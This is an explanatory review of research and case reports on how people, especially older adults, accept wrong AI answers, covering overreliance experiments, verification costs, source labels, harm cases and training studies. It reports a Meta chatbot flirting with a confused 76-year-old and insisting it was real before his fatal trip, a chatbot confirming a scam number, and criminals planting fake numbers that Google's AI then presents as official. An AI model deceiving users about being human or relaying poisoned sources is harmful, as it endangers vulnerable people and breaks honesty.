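Which of them does better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the questions are about medicines, and following a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as ignoring a right one. Ann's mistakes then add up to 200 units of harm and Bill's to 88. But if the questions are about when to call an ambulance, ignoring a right answer may be twice as bad as following a wrong one. In that case, Ann's total is 20 and Bill's is 24.

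Someone who accepted 80 of the answers at random would make 32 mistakes on average, twice as many as Bill. Bill accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and the 50-point difference measures how well he tells them apart. A study that records only how often people follow an assistant would have the same result for Bill and the random picker.

Adults in general seem poor at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, with more than 1,300 participants. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, people accepted 93% of the AI's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Studies of older people need a younger comparison group, because researchers could easily find similar rates and mistake them for an effect of age.

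### Losing "I don't know"

Many experiments make people choose an answer, but in ordinary life they can leave a question open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline to answer in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that people rarely write about, so the language model they used got almost all of them wrong.

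In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. In another experiment, when no money depended on the answers, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, yet average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they asked the AI about 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without the incentive, and 17% of their answers were correct. People without AI got 33% right with the same incentive.

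Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who follow advice this bad cannot be sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The advice was unreliable in these experiments, but participants who had found chatbots reliable elsewhere had some reason to expect help. The experiments show how people behave when a system fails on an unusual subject, but they don't measure how often it would mislead them on everyday questions.

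In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and when no money was at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. AI summaries on search pages also appear without being requested, and more Americans over 65 read them than use chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues report no comparison by age, so it is unclear whether older people stop answering "I don't know" as readily as younger people do.

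### What a check costs

Verification takes time, and most checks only confirm that the answer was right. If each check takes t minutes, a share e of the answers is wrong, and a check catches a share d of the errors, the average time needed to find one error is

t ÷ (e × d)

If a check takes three minutes and catches 60% of errors, finding one error takes an average of 25 minutes when 20% of answers are wrong and 100 minutes when 5% are wrong.

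Checking every answer therefore catches fewer errors as assistants improve, and people who check less over time are not necessarily careless. Bill accepted 8 wrong answers per 100 from an assistant that was right 80% of the time. If he switched to one that was right 95% of the time and stopped checking, he would accept only 5.

A hundred minutes is far too long to spend avoiding a wrong film date, but it may be worth spending to avoid a dangerous combination of medicines. People can also spend less time per error by checking only the answers they doubt. If 40% of those are wrong, finding an error takes 12.5 minutes on average. Knowledge of a subject helps partly because it makes people better at choosing which answers to check.

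Someone who types slowly and needs six minutes to check an answer spends twice as long for each error found as someone who needs three. It may therefore be reasonable for older people who type slowly to leave recipes unchecked and ask a pharmacist about their tablets.

### Wrong answers with a search engine at hand

Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did when checking was easy. They recruited 199 people online, aged 19 to 78, and gave each six factual questions with four options each. The page already showed a chatbot's answer to each question, and three of the six answers each person saw were wrong. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

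A button next to the chatbot opened Google's search results, and participants could also consult other chatbots. Participants had installed a browser extension that logged the address of every page they opened during the task, so the researchers didn't have to rely on their accounts of whether they had checked the answers.

Most participants either checked every answer or checked none. Eighty-two opened at least one ordinary web page (as opposed to an AI tool) for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Their trust in chatbots was a much better predictor of whether they checked. A rough conversion of the published model suggests that the odds of opening an ordinary web page fell by more than half with each standard deviation increase in trust.

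Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something people had before the task, but they measured it after the six questions. Someone who had just noticed three errors by the chatbot would probably report less trust. The link could therefore run in both directions, and measuring trust before the task would have helped to separate the two directions.

The next table shows how the odds of answering correctly change when a characteristic increases by one standard deviation. A value above 1 means the odds increase.

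| Characteristic | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Familiarity with AI terms | No clear effect | 1.5 |
| Confidence in one's own answer | No clear effect | 1.5 |

People with more trust rejected fewer right answers (underreliance) but accepted more wrong ones (overreliance). Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Their suspicion made them reject more answers overall, without helping them much to identify the wrong ones.

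Familiarity with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt" helped people when the chatbot was wrong and did not clearly hurt them when it was right. Participants who knew more of these terms did not check its answers significantly more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. However, participants rated their own familiarity, and their ratings could partly reflect an interest in technology.

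Opening more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate, but Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which web sources disagree and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A participant who looked up the mirror question could easily find a page that named elephants. These choices made d in the formula above low. It should be much higher for someone who checks a dose against the leaflet in the packet.

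In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025), participants who had both a chatbot and a search engine for health questions also checked answers often but inconsistently. Those who switched from the chatbot to the search engine mostly did so to verify an answer, but participants accepted many other answers unchecked. Their final answers were correct 61.4% of the time, compared with 65% in an earlier study where people did the same tasks with only a search engine.

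Yazan and colleagues compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. In their statistical model, a typical participant had about a 35% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral version and 53% from the warm one. Warmth multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.1 when the chatbot was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. They emphasise that only the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant, but the two effects are so similar in size that warmth more likely made people accept more answers of both kinds. It did not clearly lower their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because many who rejected its answer then chose another wrong option.

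Yazan and colleagues left age out of their models, so the experiment does not estimate whether older participants accepted more wrong answers. They did this partly because earlier research found that age groups differ little in how they use chatbots to look for information, but people who use chatbots equally often can still differ in what they believe.

Older participants knew slightly fewer AI terms (a correlation of −0.20). If age affected accuracy only through this gap, being one standard deviation older would lower the odds of answering correctly after a wrong chatbot answer by only about 8%. The average participant was 46, and most people who began the survey dropped out after reading about the browser extension. Less confident older users were probably among them.

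### Source labels and reminders for people over 60

Assistants can also encourage people to check answers. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments with faulty AI answers and found that showing sources reduces reliance on wrong answers, probably because it makes checking easier. Explanations without sources can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that AI makes mistakes had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising.

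Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in their overview examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. If a warning has no effect on reliance, researchers who measured nothing else cannot tell whether people ignored the warning or tried to check the answer and failed.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested source labels and a reminder on 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over. Participants saw screenshots of a chatbot answering a travel or service question and a question about sleep and tiredness. For half the participants, chosen at random, the screenshots also had labels such as "authoritative source A" and a note that the answer might be incomplete and that they should check it.

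The additions raised participants' intention to check from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale, while their intention to follow the advice stayed at about 5. Everyone could also click a line for information about sources, and 42% of the group with labels did so, compared with 27% of the others. But 30% of the group with labels had been to college, compared with 14% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, the increase in clicks was no longer statistically significant.

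Yu and colleagues showed participants only cautious answers with no planted errors, and the labels did not refer to real sources. So the experiment shows that a reminder made older people slightly more cautious, but not that it helped them catch mistakes. Participants who saw the reminder also rated the answers as a little less trustworthy, even though nothing was wrong with them. The reminder's effect on participants' intentions was about the same at every level of digital skill, which is encouraging for people who struggle with technology. The experiment had no younger comparison group.

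### Counterarguments to a moral judgment

Tamura and colleagues compared 56 participants aged 19 to 28 with 74 aged 65 to 83 on moral questions. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

Each participant rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing five arguments against it. Participants read the text aloud and rated the sacrifice again. A second rating in the opposite half of the scale counted as a reversal.

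| Participants who reversed their judgment | Switch dilemma | Footbridge dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | 37% |
| Aged 19–28 | 23% | 32% |
| Aged 65–83 | 39% | 41% |
| Difference in points (approximate 95% confidence interval) | 16 (0 to 32) | 8 (−8 to 25) |

Across both dilemmas, the difference in reversals between the age groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Older participants did move significantly further along the scale in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

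In the switch dilemma, the older group had 2.1 times the younger group's odds of reversing their first judgment, and 4.6 times after adjustment for confidence, cognitive scores, experience with language models and other factors. The adjusted estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 15.5. One likely reason for the increase is that older people were more confident in their first judgments, and confident people usually stick to what they said.

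Cognitive scores were related to reversals only in the footbridge dilemma. Older people who reversed their judgment there scored lower on nine of the ten parts of an intelligence test than those who did not. In the sample as a whole, a score 15 points lower was associated with about two and a half times the odds of reversing. Neither trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted reversals in either dilemma.

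These results do not fully fit the theory that older people change their minds because they have fewer mental resources. The age groups differed more clearly in the switch dilemma, but older people who changed their minds there had similar test scores to those who didn't. Test scores did make a difference in the footbridge dilemma, where the age groups differed less.

A more basic problem is that no group rated the dilemmas twice without seeing a counterargument. Some people will move from 3 to 4 on second thoughts, and that counts as a reversal. If older people or those with lower test scores answer less consistently, they would reverse more often even if ChatGPT had no influence on them. The study also had no group that read the same arguments from a human author. Participants read the text aloud in front of an experimenter who had just reminded them of their first answer, so some may have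 felt they should take the objection seriously. Researchers could randomly assign participants to the ChatGPT video, the same text under a philosopher's name, or an unrelated text of the same length.

Trolley dilemmas have no correct answer, so they are also a poor guide to how people handle factual questions. People can look up or remember facts, and wrongly changing their mind about one can do harm. People who are unsure of a fact often don't know it, so it is sensible for them to take advice from an assistant that is usually right. The video format could have made the arguments less persuasive than a real conversation, where ChatGPT can respond to objections, or more impressive to the many older participants who had never used ChatGPT.

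Another experiment supports the finding about confidence. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?* (2025), people made a decision, saw an algorithm's advice and could then change their minds. The more confident they were at first, the less they relied on the advice. Reliance also fell with age, by 0.36 percentage points a year. If that decline is steady, a 70-year-old would be about 14 points less likely to rely on the advice than a 30-year-old. The advice did not come from a chatbot, so the result does not directly contradict the Japanese one, but it makes it less plausible that older people generally defer to machines.

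### Medical advice and a choice of music

Denecke and Gabarron did include wrong answers. Their participants read 15 chatbot replies about health problems, five of which the researchers had classed as inaccurate. No clinician checked this classification. When the published counts are pooled, participants thought 23% of the inaccurate replies were accurate and 14% of the accurate ones were inaccurate. They did worst on a headache with disturbed vision, where 36% believed the inaccurate advice, and best on heartburn, where 11% did.

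These error rates are much lower than in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where people accepted 80% of wrong answers. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Denecke and Gabarron asked people whether each reply was accurate, which invites them to look for mistakes. Shaw and Nave's participants were trying to answer questions with the AI's help, as people at home usually are.

This study found no significant link between age and trust, but it does not settle whether one exists. Few participants were older, and the analysis estimated a single effect of age for all 15 replies together. If older participants had trusted the inaccurate replies more and the accurate ones less, the two differences could have cancelled out. Researchers need to estimate the effect of age separately for accurate and inaccurate replies.

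The people most easily persuaded by a language model may also have the most to gain from its help. In *Preference-Aligned Options from Generative AI Compensates for Age-Related Cognitive Decline*, Ishibashi, Tamura and colleagues (2025) asked 56 younger and 74 older adults to choose music for a road trip and for a journey into space. Participants either thought of the options themselves or got suggestions from GPT-4o that matched their tastes. The suggestions made choosing feel easier for both age groups, especially for the space journey.

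Without suggestions, older people with lower cognitive scores remembered fewer options, found the choice harder and were less satisfied with it. These links were much weaker with suggestions. The study comes from the same laboratory as the trolley experiment and has identical group sizes, so both may have used the same participants.

The experiment used songs, which can't be wrong answers, so it shows a benefit of cognitive offloading without its main risk. Someone who asks for three pension options also doesn't have to remember them, but one of the options may not exist. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that unchanged overall satisfaction means people kept their autonomy, but that doesn't follow, since people can be just as satisfied when they choose from a list that a machine drew up.

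### Do older people accept more wrong answers?

These experiments do not show that older people accept wrong chatbot answers more often than younger people do. None of them gave both groups the same right and wrong answers and compared how many of each they accepted. The switch dilemma suggests that older people may be easier to sway, as does earlier research in which they rated poor health websites as more credible than younger adults did. The experiment with algorithmic advice suggests the opposite. The large effects come from studies of adults in general, who accept wrong answers so often that older people may not be able to do much worse.

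A higher risk is more plausible for some older people than for all of them. In the footbridge dilemma, older participants with lower cognitive scores were more likely to give way, and the group as a whole scored well above the average for their age. People with mild cognitive impairment could be more affected, but nobody in these experiments had a diagnosis of dementia or was recruited because of memory problems.

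Knowledge protects people when it lets them recognise the error themselves. The 82-year-old who caught chatbots making mistakes about events he had taken part in did not need a second source. Feeling familiar with a subject, however, made Yazan and colleagues' participants more likely to accept a wrong answer. Their average familiarity was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so few of them had real expertise. The result may not apply to people who do, such as a retired nurse asking about wound dressings.

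Outdated knowledge can also lead people to reject correct answers. Someone who learned decades ago that a daily aspirin prevents heart attacks, and is still confident of it, may dismiss a chatbot's accurate statement that healthy people over 60 should not routinely start taking it.

Understanding how chatbots fail seems to protect people from wrong answers more than experience with chatbots does. Prior use of a language model made no difference in the trolley experiment, and having asked a chatbot for medical advice made no significant difference to trust in Denecke and Gabarron's study. Familiarity with AI terms did help when the chatbot was wrong. Long-term users may learn how to get an answer but not when to doubt it, particularly if they never find out which answers were false.

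A study comparing age groups directly would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in overreliance, if each participant saw one wrong answer. If each participant saw ten wrong answers, fewer than 200 people in each group should be enough, assuming they were about as consistent as Yazan and colleagues' participants. Researchers would also need to recruit some of the older participants outside online panels, because people who fill in web surveys for money are unlikely to be the ones who find checking answers hardest.

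## Case reports: harm after relying on an assistant

Researchers can't let volunteers act on dangerous advice, so the evidence of serious harm comes from individual cases described by doctors and journalists. In these cases, people aged about 60 and over were harmed after they acted on a wrong or misleading answer, mistook a machine for a person, or received false information that criminals had planted where an assistant would find it. Improving a model's factual knowledge would reduce its mistakes, but the model could still pose as a person or repeat a planted phone number.

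### Wrong and misleading answers

A 60-year-old man went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, trace his paranoia and hallucinations to bromide. For three months he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable without medication two weeks after he left.

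The man decided on his own to cut out chloride after reading about the harm salt does. He told the doctors he had consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace chloride. They never saw the conversation, and they think the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

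Chance and earlier messages affect what a language model writes, so this retest shows only that ChatGPT could mention bromide. The man may have read a correct statement about cleaning and applied it to food. If so, a question about how he planned to use the substance would have protected him better than a more accurate list of substitutes.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, referred reporters to its terms of use, under which people should not rely on its output as a sole source (Live Science, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*). A spokesperson also said the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice (Live Science, *Diagnostic dilemma*).

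A Swiss case report does include part of the patient's conversation with the assistant. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had episodes of double vision a few days after a heart procedure. The specialist who had treated him called this a harmless after-effect but told him to see a doctor or go to hospital if it came back. When it did, he asked ChatGPT, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?"

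ChatGPT replied that it was possible and usually temporary, and that he should inform his doctor. The printed excerpt of the reply does not mention stroke. He stayed at home for about 24 hours, then called an ambulance after a third episode. He had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that often comes before a full stroke. He went home after two days with no lasting symptoms.

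When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the man's symptoms could be a stroke, its answer was to seek care without delay. The man had already suspected a stroke and, by his own account, hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. His question was different from theirs and left room for a reassuring answer, and ChatGPT did not ask him for more details.

The title's claim that the delay was "caused by ChatGPT" overstates the evidence. A doctor had reassured the patient first, and both the doctor and ChatGPT had told him to contact a physician. He might have stayed at home without the chatbot, though he described its answer as a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment".

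### A patient who checked the sources

In August 2024, an oncologist recommended treatment to Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle who had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. Riley became convinced that he had a rare complication that the treatment would make worse, although his scans and blood tests showed no sign of it. To support this, he relied partly on a report from Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers with citations, which he sent to his doctor.

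According to The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, Riley often read the papers that AI tools cited to check whether they matched the answers. His son Ben emailed the report to two researchers whose work it cited. One of them, David Bond, found that the report relied on studies only loosely related to its claims and included percentages that seemed invented. Bond could not recognise his research in the summary. Both researchers urged Riley to listen to his oncologist.

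Riley finally agreed to treatment because his health was failing, but by then he was too frail to tolerate it well. He died in December 2025, aged 75, and leukaemia was one of the official causes of death.

Riley's scientific training and habit of checking did not protect him. Opening a cited paper confirms that it exists, but judging whether it supports a claim about a particular patient takes specialist knowledge. His son found the error with two emails, but the correction did not change Riley's mind.

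In *The role of AI in the death of my father*, Ben Riley wrote, "I don't think AI killed my father." He thought his father, who feared hospitals, might have found other research to justify refusing treatment. Perplexity said it was "deeply saddened" and committed to improving accuracy. Within three months of the essay, Perplexity and three other large technology companies released new health tools for consumers.

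### A machine taken for a person

One evening in March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, set off for New York with a suitcase to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot character whom he took for a real woman. He knew the character from Facebook Messenger. He had never fully recovered his concentration after a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He fell on the way to the train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

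*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) is based on the full transcript of Wongbandue's conversation with the chatbot, about a thousand words long, which his family gave to Reuters. His first message was the single letter "T". The chatbot flirted with him, said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and proposed meeting. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it replied "I'm REAL" and later gave him a street address and a door code.

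Wongbandue tried to check whether he was talking to a real person by asking the chatbot itself. A notice at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages, but the first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the character's name, beside a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. The experiments on voices and the word "I" found small effects on trust, but everyone in them knew that a machine was answering, so they don't show what happens when someone doesn't know.

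The transcript establishes what the chatbot wrote, but not how much his illness contributed. His family had been waiting to have him screened for dementia. His wife and daughter both tried to talk him out of going, and his wife hid his phone. A human fraudster might have drawn him out of the house in the same way, and his wife suspected that this was happening.

Meta declined to comment on the death. After questions from Reuters, it removed passages from its internal rules that allowed romantic role play with children. It kept those that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue died, a Reuters reporter found that Meta's characters were still suggesting meetings and insisting they were real.

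New York requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Wongbandue's chat began with a disclosure, but the chatbot then told him it was real. His daughter thought he would probably have stayed at home if it had not, so banning chatbots from claiming to be real might protect people like him better than another disclosure.

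### Phone numbers planted by criminals

Criminals have found a way to get false customer-service numbers into AI answers. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes how they break into the websites of universities, charities and government bodies and add PDF files containing the numbers. The sites' administrators don't see the files, but Google's software can still read them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and its chatbot-like AI Mode then present the numbers as official.

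In these cases the model may be repeating its source accurately, so a low hallucination rate doesn't protect users. A link to the source may even reassure them, since it leads to a real university's website.

Marcia Hannon was travelling to Geneva in a group of six people in their 70s and 80s when Swiss International Air Lines changed one of their flights. The phone number on the tickets didn't work, and 47 people were ahead of her in the airline's chat queue. She searched Google, called the number it displayed and reached a man who promised to change the tickets. She signed a card authorisation that carried the airline's logo, and a company with no link to the airline tried to charge her $4,500. American Express had already flagged the payment as suspicious.

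Couch-Friedman does not say whether Hannon's number came from an AI summary or an ordinary search result. Other accounts identify the assistant but not the victim's age. Jacobs's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* is about a cruise passenger, and another traveller complained to the Better Business Bureau (BBB), an American consumer organisation. Willison's *Man caught in scam* (2024) is about a Facebook user. AARP's *Frequent Flier Lands in a $12,000 Scam* is about a retired engineer who used a search engine.

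| Source | Age of victim | Where the number came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch-Friedman | 70s or 80s | Google, AI summary or ordinary result | Card company flagged a $4,500 charge |
| Jacobs | Not given | Google's AI Overview | Fraudulent card charges within a day |
| BBB | Not given | Google's AI assistant | Caller gave away personal information |
| Willison | Not given | Google search, then confirmed by Meta AI | Caught in the scam |
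| AARP | Retired | Search engine, no AI mentioned | Lost $12,137 |

The Facebook user was suspicious enough to check the number with a second system, Meta's chatbot. He asked whether it was a Facebook help line, and the chatbot falsely replied that it was "indeed a legitimate Facebook support number".

The fraud is older than AI summaries. Bend Bulletin's *Your searches on Google for airline customer service* (2024) described false airline numbers near the top of ordinary search results and noted that nobody knew how often people fell for them. AI answers may have made the fraud more common, or may only have given scammers another way to reach people. In September 2026, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI were sending people to fake call centres.

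Hannon and the retired engineer both searched for a phone number because they couldn't get help through the airline's own channels. If an airline answers its phone, callers have no reason to search, whatever their age or skill with computers.

### How cases become public

A single well-documented case proves that a route to harm exists, but it can't show how often harm occurs, because nobody counts the people who asked similar questions and came to no harm. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI figures that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in a million of them came to serious harm each week, there would be about 12,000 cases a year. A handful of published reports is consistent with that rate or with one a thousand times lower.

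Cases become public for reasons that have little to do with how common such harm is. Joe Riley's son writes a newsletter about AI and had access to his father's medical record. A family without that knowledge or access might have seen only that he put off his treatment. Wongbandue's family found the messages because they searched his phone for the friend in New York.

Harm that an assistant prevents usually leaves no patient or police report to write about. One exception is a 77-year-old man in Bengaluru, India, who had already lost 6.71 million rupees to a fake investment scheme. D'Souza, in the Deccan Herald, reports that an answer from ChatGPT helped him avoid losing more. The account rests on what the man told the police, which is weaker evidence than a transcript. In IBTimes UK's *Saved by ChatGPT*, a widow likewise escaped a further demand from a scammer who had already taken her money.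 Probably neither case would have been reported if ChatGPT had warned the victim before the first payment.

Surveys can cover help as well as harm. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in Saudi Arabia in which 22.3% of participants had postponed a visit to a doctor because AI reassured them, and 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it. Some of the postponed visits were probably unnecessary, and so were some of the visits people made. Researchers would need to know what was wrong with each person to weigh the harm against the benefit.

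Public databases of AI incidents do not fill the gap, because they depend largely on published stories. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1426* describes Riley's case but omits his age. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that includes Wongbandue's death in *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025). A second entry, *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026), covers the prize that Reuters won for its reporting on Meta and again mentions a death, so a count of entries could include the same man twice.

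### Data for comparing age groups

No published figures give the rate of such incidents by age. The number of published cases in an age group depends on three things:

published cases = users × risk per user × chance that a case becomes public

In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 27% of Americans under 30 and 11% of those aged 65 and over got medical advice from chatbots. If the two groups were the same size and each had ten published cases, the risk per user would seem about 2.5 times as high in the older group. But the real risks would be equal if doctors were about 2.5 times as likely to discover and write up a case in an older patient.

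The same mistake can do older people more damage, so a higher risk among them would not prove that they believe more wrong answers. A 25-year-old who fell on the way to a train would be more likely to survive, and a day's delay matters more for someone with a heart condition.

Emergency departments and poison centres could collect better data by asking every patient, whatever their age, whether they had consulted an assistant and could show the conversation. Staff would need to record the patient's age, any memory problems, the assistant's name and version, and whether a relative had typed the question. They should also count people who came in because an assistant told them to. A survey of the general population, using the same age bands, would show how many people ask assistants about health.

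Even without that survey, hospitals could compare patients with stroke symptoms who arrived late with those who arrived promptly, separately for each age group. If assistants delay people, a larger share of the late arrivals should have consulted one. But hesitant people, like the Swiss patient, may also be more likely to ask a chatbot, so researchers would have to find out what each person had already intended to do when they consulted one.

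Banks are well placed to do the same for fraud because they already know their customers' ages. They would need to ask each victim where the phone number came from and keep any screenshot.

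## Training and help: studies that try to close the gap

A course can lead older people to use an assistant more, get more useful results from it, or judge its answers more accurately, but improving one of these does not guarantee the others. Someone who learns to ask ChatGPT about their medicines every day, and believes every reply, may be worse off. Researchers have mostly measured use, self-rated skill and well-being, which are easier to record than how accurately people judge answers.

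### Ten residents who kept using Alexa

Many older people who own a smart speaker use it less over time because they find little of value to do with it. In *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults*, Upadhyay, Heung and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten residents of an American assisted living community, aged 70 to 86, who had kept using Alexa for at least a year.

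A start-up called Soundmind had installed Echo speakers there in the rooms of residents who wanted one and demonstrated them in person. Staff then gave out a one-page flyer every week with things to ask, such as how to say "happy birthday" in Korean. One man kept his flyer on the wall above the speaker. Soundmind also built an Alexa app that told residents the day's menu and activities.

All ten residents used Alexa every day. Six described learning from the flyers and six from the demonstrations. One man asked it for spellings while he did the morning crossword, then had it play soft music while he shaved. But three residents wanted to set reminders and did not know how. One of them was waiting to hear whether a growth on her back was cancer, and she wanted Alexa to remind her to call the doctor.

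In a 2023 press release, *‘Alexa, set the alarm for me to take my medication’*, the University of Michigan announced that older adults use Alexa devices more often with training and flyers. The study can't show this, because it included only residents who had used Alexa for a year. Upadhyay and colleagues could have heard the same accounts even if 90 of 100 residents given a speaker had stopped using it. They acknowledge that they did not interview anyone who had abandoned Alexa. They also had no usage logs and no comparison group that received speakers without training.

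Even if the programme helped, the same people received the flyers, the demonstrations and the free speaker, so nobody can tell which made the difference. The interviews took place in late 2020, when pandemic rules kept residents in their rooms and gave them an extra reason to talk to the speaker.

*Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* summarises better evidence, from a randomised trial of general technology training. The trial involved 97 rural Americans aged 65 and over, and the training group had three months of individual lessons at home. Trained and untrained people used technology at similar rates at the six-month follow-up, but use later rose more in the trained group, so a trial that ended at six months would have suggested that the lessons had no effect on use.

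None of this help addressed how to judge Alexa's answers. The flyers encouraged residents to ask more questions, and some used Alexa to check facts they half remembered. One had come to use Alexa to check other information, and found it quicker than "going online verifying the data".

### Turning a vague complaint into a clear question

Help can also come from the assistant itself, but older people often struggle to describe a technical problem, according to *Helping the Helper* (Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 57 questions about phones and tablets from 27 people aged 60 to 87. Twenty-four of the questions lacked essential context, such as the device or the app. One person described a locked phone as "power going off".

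The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, work through each question in steps. It first identified what was missing and wrote up to three follow-up questions. For example, a 66-year-old woman complained that her wolf videos no longer turned when she turned her phone. A helper would need to know which phone she had and whether other apps had the same problem. Once the model had the answers, it rewrote the problem as a short question suitable for a Google search, then proposed a single solution.

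Experts graded the solutions to 48 of the questions.

| Question and source of the solution | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, Google | 35% | 2% | 63% |
| Rewritten question, Google | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Rewritten question, GPT-4o | 69% | 15% | 17% |

Rewriting the questions nearly doubled the share of correct solutions from Google, but part of the gain came from extra information. GPT-4o asked follow-up questions, and the answers came from earlier conversations in which a human helper had already drawn out the details and solved the problem. Sharifi and colleagues never asked GPT-4o to solve the original questions straight away, so the results do not show whether chatbot users need the rewriting step. GPT-4o's own solutions were incorrect twice as often as Google's (8 of 48, compared with 4), though the 8 probably include three questions to which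 it replied "I do not know".

The system did not solve anyone's problem during the study. Human helpers and researchers had already resolved 55 of the 57. Sharifi and colleagues showed the solutions that experts had rated correct to 34 other people, aged 63 to 91. In 81.6% of responses, participants said they could follow the solution, and in another 13.1% they answered "maybe". The abstract's figure of 94.7% "highly actionable" combines these two groups, but nobody tried to carry out a solution. If the rates held in real use, about 56% of problems (0.69 × 0.82) would get a correct solution that the person felt able to follow, and some of those people would still get stuck.

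Younger helpers may benefit too. In one test, 48 adults aged 19 to 47 reported understanding 94% of the rewritten questions and 66% of the originals. However, they always read the original first, so some of the improvement may come from reading about the same problem twice.

### What courses on generative AI have measured

Courses for older people range from a single session to a dozen workshops.

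| Course | Content | Length | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* | How language models work and fail, a demonstration, free practice | 90 minutes | 25 residents | Survey responses and usability ratings, straight afterwards |
| *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* | Lessons from a chatbot called Litti | Self-directed | Aged 65+ | Higher AI literacy scores |
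| Peng and colleagues | Making songs, images and stories | 10 lessons | 23 people aged 56–75 | Better well-being, less loneliness |
| Ho and colleagues | Making art, music and chatbots with ChatGPT | 12 workshops | 30 older adults | Better well-being |

The workshop in *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (2026) came closest to teaching judgment. Instructors spent the first half hour explaining what language models can and can't do, including that they make mistakes. But the residents took the survey at the end of the same session, so it could only capture first impressions. Also, 84% of them already went online several times a day.

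In *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution*, a study of the chatbot Litti, participants' scores rose for knowledge, ethics, and detection and safety. The study had no control group, and the researchers suggest comparing Litti with a video or website that teaches the same things to see whether the chatbot adds anything. Many participants were highly educated and had used AI before.

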